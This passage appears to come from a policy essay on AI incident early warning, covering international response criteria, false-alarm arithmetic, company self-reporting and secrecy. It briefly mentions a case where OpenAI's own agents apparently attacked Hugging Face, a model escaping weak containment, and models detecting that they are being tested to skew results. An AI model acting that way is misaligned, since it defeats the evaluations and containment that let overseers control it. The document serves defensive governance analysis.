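However, Easterly wants the council to ask what "the most dangerous plausible story" behind the signals could be. Tversky and Kahneman's experiments suggest that a group asked for such a story every week will start to believe its stories. Her historical examples, which include the attacks of September 11 and the Fukushima nuclear disaster, are all cases where the warning came true, so we can't learn from them how many similar warnings came to nothing in the same years. The assessment would be more useful if members also wrote down a probability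 for each scenario before discussing it, and someone later compared those figures with events.

### Warnings between countries

Gomez and colleagues propose eight criteria for deciding when an incident in one country may need a response from several. They first ask whether AI contributed to the incident and whether the incident is within scope. Three kinds of event then call for immediate international action, even if nobody has been hurt: AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The remaining criteria cover near misses, repeated incidents with a common cause, and the harm's severity, permanence and spread across borders.

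The immediate triggers follow the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report even a single case of smallpox. The rule on repeated incidents follows EU financial regulation, which makes companies count related computer failures together. This matters for AI because many small harms can add up. At the peak of one episode, users of xAI's Grok were generating about 6,700 sexualised images an hour without the consent of the people shown. A single image might rate 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, but Gomez and colleagues rate the whole pattern at 4 or 5. The German wiki raises the same issue, since its 14,666 edits were significant only when taken together.

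Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten incidents. Under the criteria, five warranted an international response, two warranted sharing information and three warranted no action. One of those three was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they had selected as a near miss. Either AI's part in the plot was too small to matter, or the criteria are still too strict. They chose the incidents and judged the results themselves, and the sample had too few minor incidents to show how often the criteria would cause a false alarm.

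The Hugging Face attack would have counted as a loss of control and triggered an immediate response, but only once OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents. Gomez and colleagues point out more generally that a trigger is useless if no one has the data it depends on.

Governments have begun to build ways to pass on such warnings. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for China to develop systems to monitor AI, warn early of its risks and respond to emergencies, but published accounts of the speech included no thresholds. Axios reported that the United States and China agreed in September 2026 on a channel for discussing AI incidents. The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but only if the government whose company lost control admitted it quickly. A shared list of triggers like the one above would make it harder to delay.

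The United Nations has a 40-member scientific panel on AI that mainly produces a yearly report on the evidence. The report can help governments agree on what the risks are, but it is too slow for a warning that has to arrive within days. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU has backed a call by Finland, Norway and 20 other countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. The American government opposes international regulation of AI, so such a body might have no access to the companies it most needs to watch.

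### How many alarms would be true

Even a good test produces mostly false alarms if few models are dangerous. Suppose evaluators test 100 models, 5 of which are past a dangerous threshold. The test catches 90 percent of those 5 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 95 (invented figures). On average it raises

5 × 0.9 + 95 × 0.1 = 4.5 + 9.5 = 14

alarms, of which 4.5, or about 32 percent, are true.

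The test is still informative. Before it, each model had a 5 percent chance of being past the threshold. Afterwards, a flagged model has a 32 percent chance and an unflagged one about 0.6 percent. Responding to all 14 alarms is worthwhile if each true alarm lets people prevent a loss more than about 3 times (14/4.5) as large as the burden of responding to one alarm.

The rarer the danger, the smaller the share of alarms that are true. If only 1 of the 100 models is past the threshold, the same test gives 0.9 true alarms and 9.9 false ones, so only about 8 percent are true. The first warnings about a new danger, which offer the most lead time, are therefore the most likely to be wrong.

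A second test can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose evaluators give the 14 flagged models another test that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first test's. It flags about 4.05 of the dangerous models and 0.95 of the safe ones, so 81 percent of the remaining alarms are true. However, the two tests together miss 0.95 of the 5 dangerous models, up from 0.5 with the first test alone. The gain is also smaller if both tests share a weakness, such as giving wrong results when a model can detect that it is being tested.

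This favours responding in stages. After the first alarm, officials can take less burdensome steps, such as demanding documents or delaying a release by a few days, and save more burdensome ones for models that fail again. The EU's alert allows this because the AI Office can ask questions or test a model before the Commission restricts it.

### Self-reporting, secrecy and lost credibility

Most of these laws depend on companies to report their own failures. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a company with a yearly turnover of €30 billion sees a 2 percent chance that outsiders will discover an unreported incident and the Commission will impose the maximum fine. The maximum is 3 percent of turnover, or €900 million, so the expected fine is €18 million. The company may expect to lose more than that from bad publicity if it reports the incident.

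One response is to make reporting safer. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report with the Commission isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and aviation investigators have long examined near misses without assigning blame. Regulators can also make it riskier for developers to stay silent. The AI Office has an anonymous channel for people who work with AI developers, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). An OpenAI employee who was worried in June could have used it. But the Office's general complaints tool doesn't cover the duties of model developers, so the outside researchers who found the edits to the German wiki had no obvious official form to use. The EU should copy California, which lets any member of the public report an incident, because outsiders found two of the summer's cases.

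Secrecy is a harder problem. Easterly's council would write classified assessments, and the EU's experts must protect confidential information. There are good reasons for this, because a detailed warning can show attackers what to do and companies won't share evidence that their rivals might read. But officials can ignore a secret warning without anyone knowing, as Lyman Briggs did when he locked the British report on the atomic bomb in his safe. A reasonable compromise is to tell the public that an alarm exists, how likely the danger is, and the deadline for responding, but withhold the technical details. The Commission could start by publishing the number of qualified alerts it receives, even if it is zero.

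False alarms may also teach people to stop listening. With the test above, where 68 percent of alarms are false, the chance that the first three are all false is

0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 ≈ 0.31.

If about two alarms in three are false, there is nearly a one in three chance that a warning body's first three alarms will all be false, even if its test works exactly as designed. The body can reduce the damage by announcing the false alarm rate in advance and by keeping its first response to an alarm small enough that people don't resent it.

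It would also have to show that its stated figure was right, which is difficult when a warning works. If a developer adds safeguards after an alarm and nothing bad happens, the public can't tell whether the safeguards prevented a disaster or there was never any danger. Evaluators can partly solve this by retesting the flagged model without its safeguards to find out whether it had the ability, but they would have to contain it more securely than OpenAI did in July.
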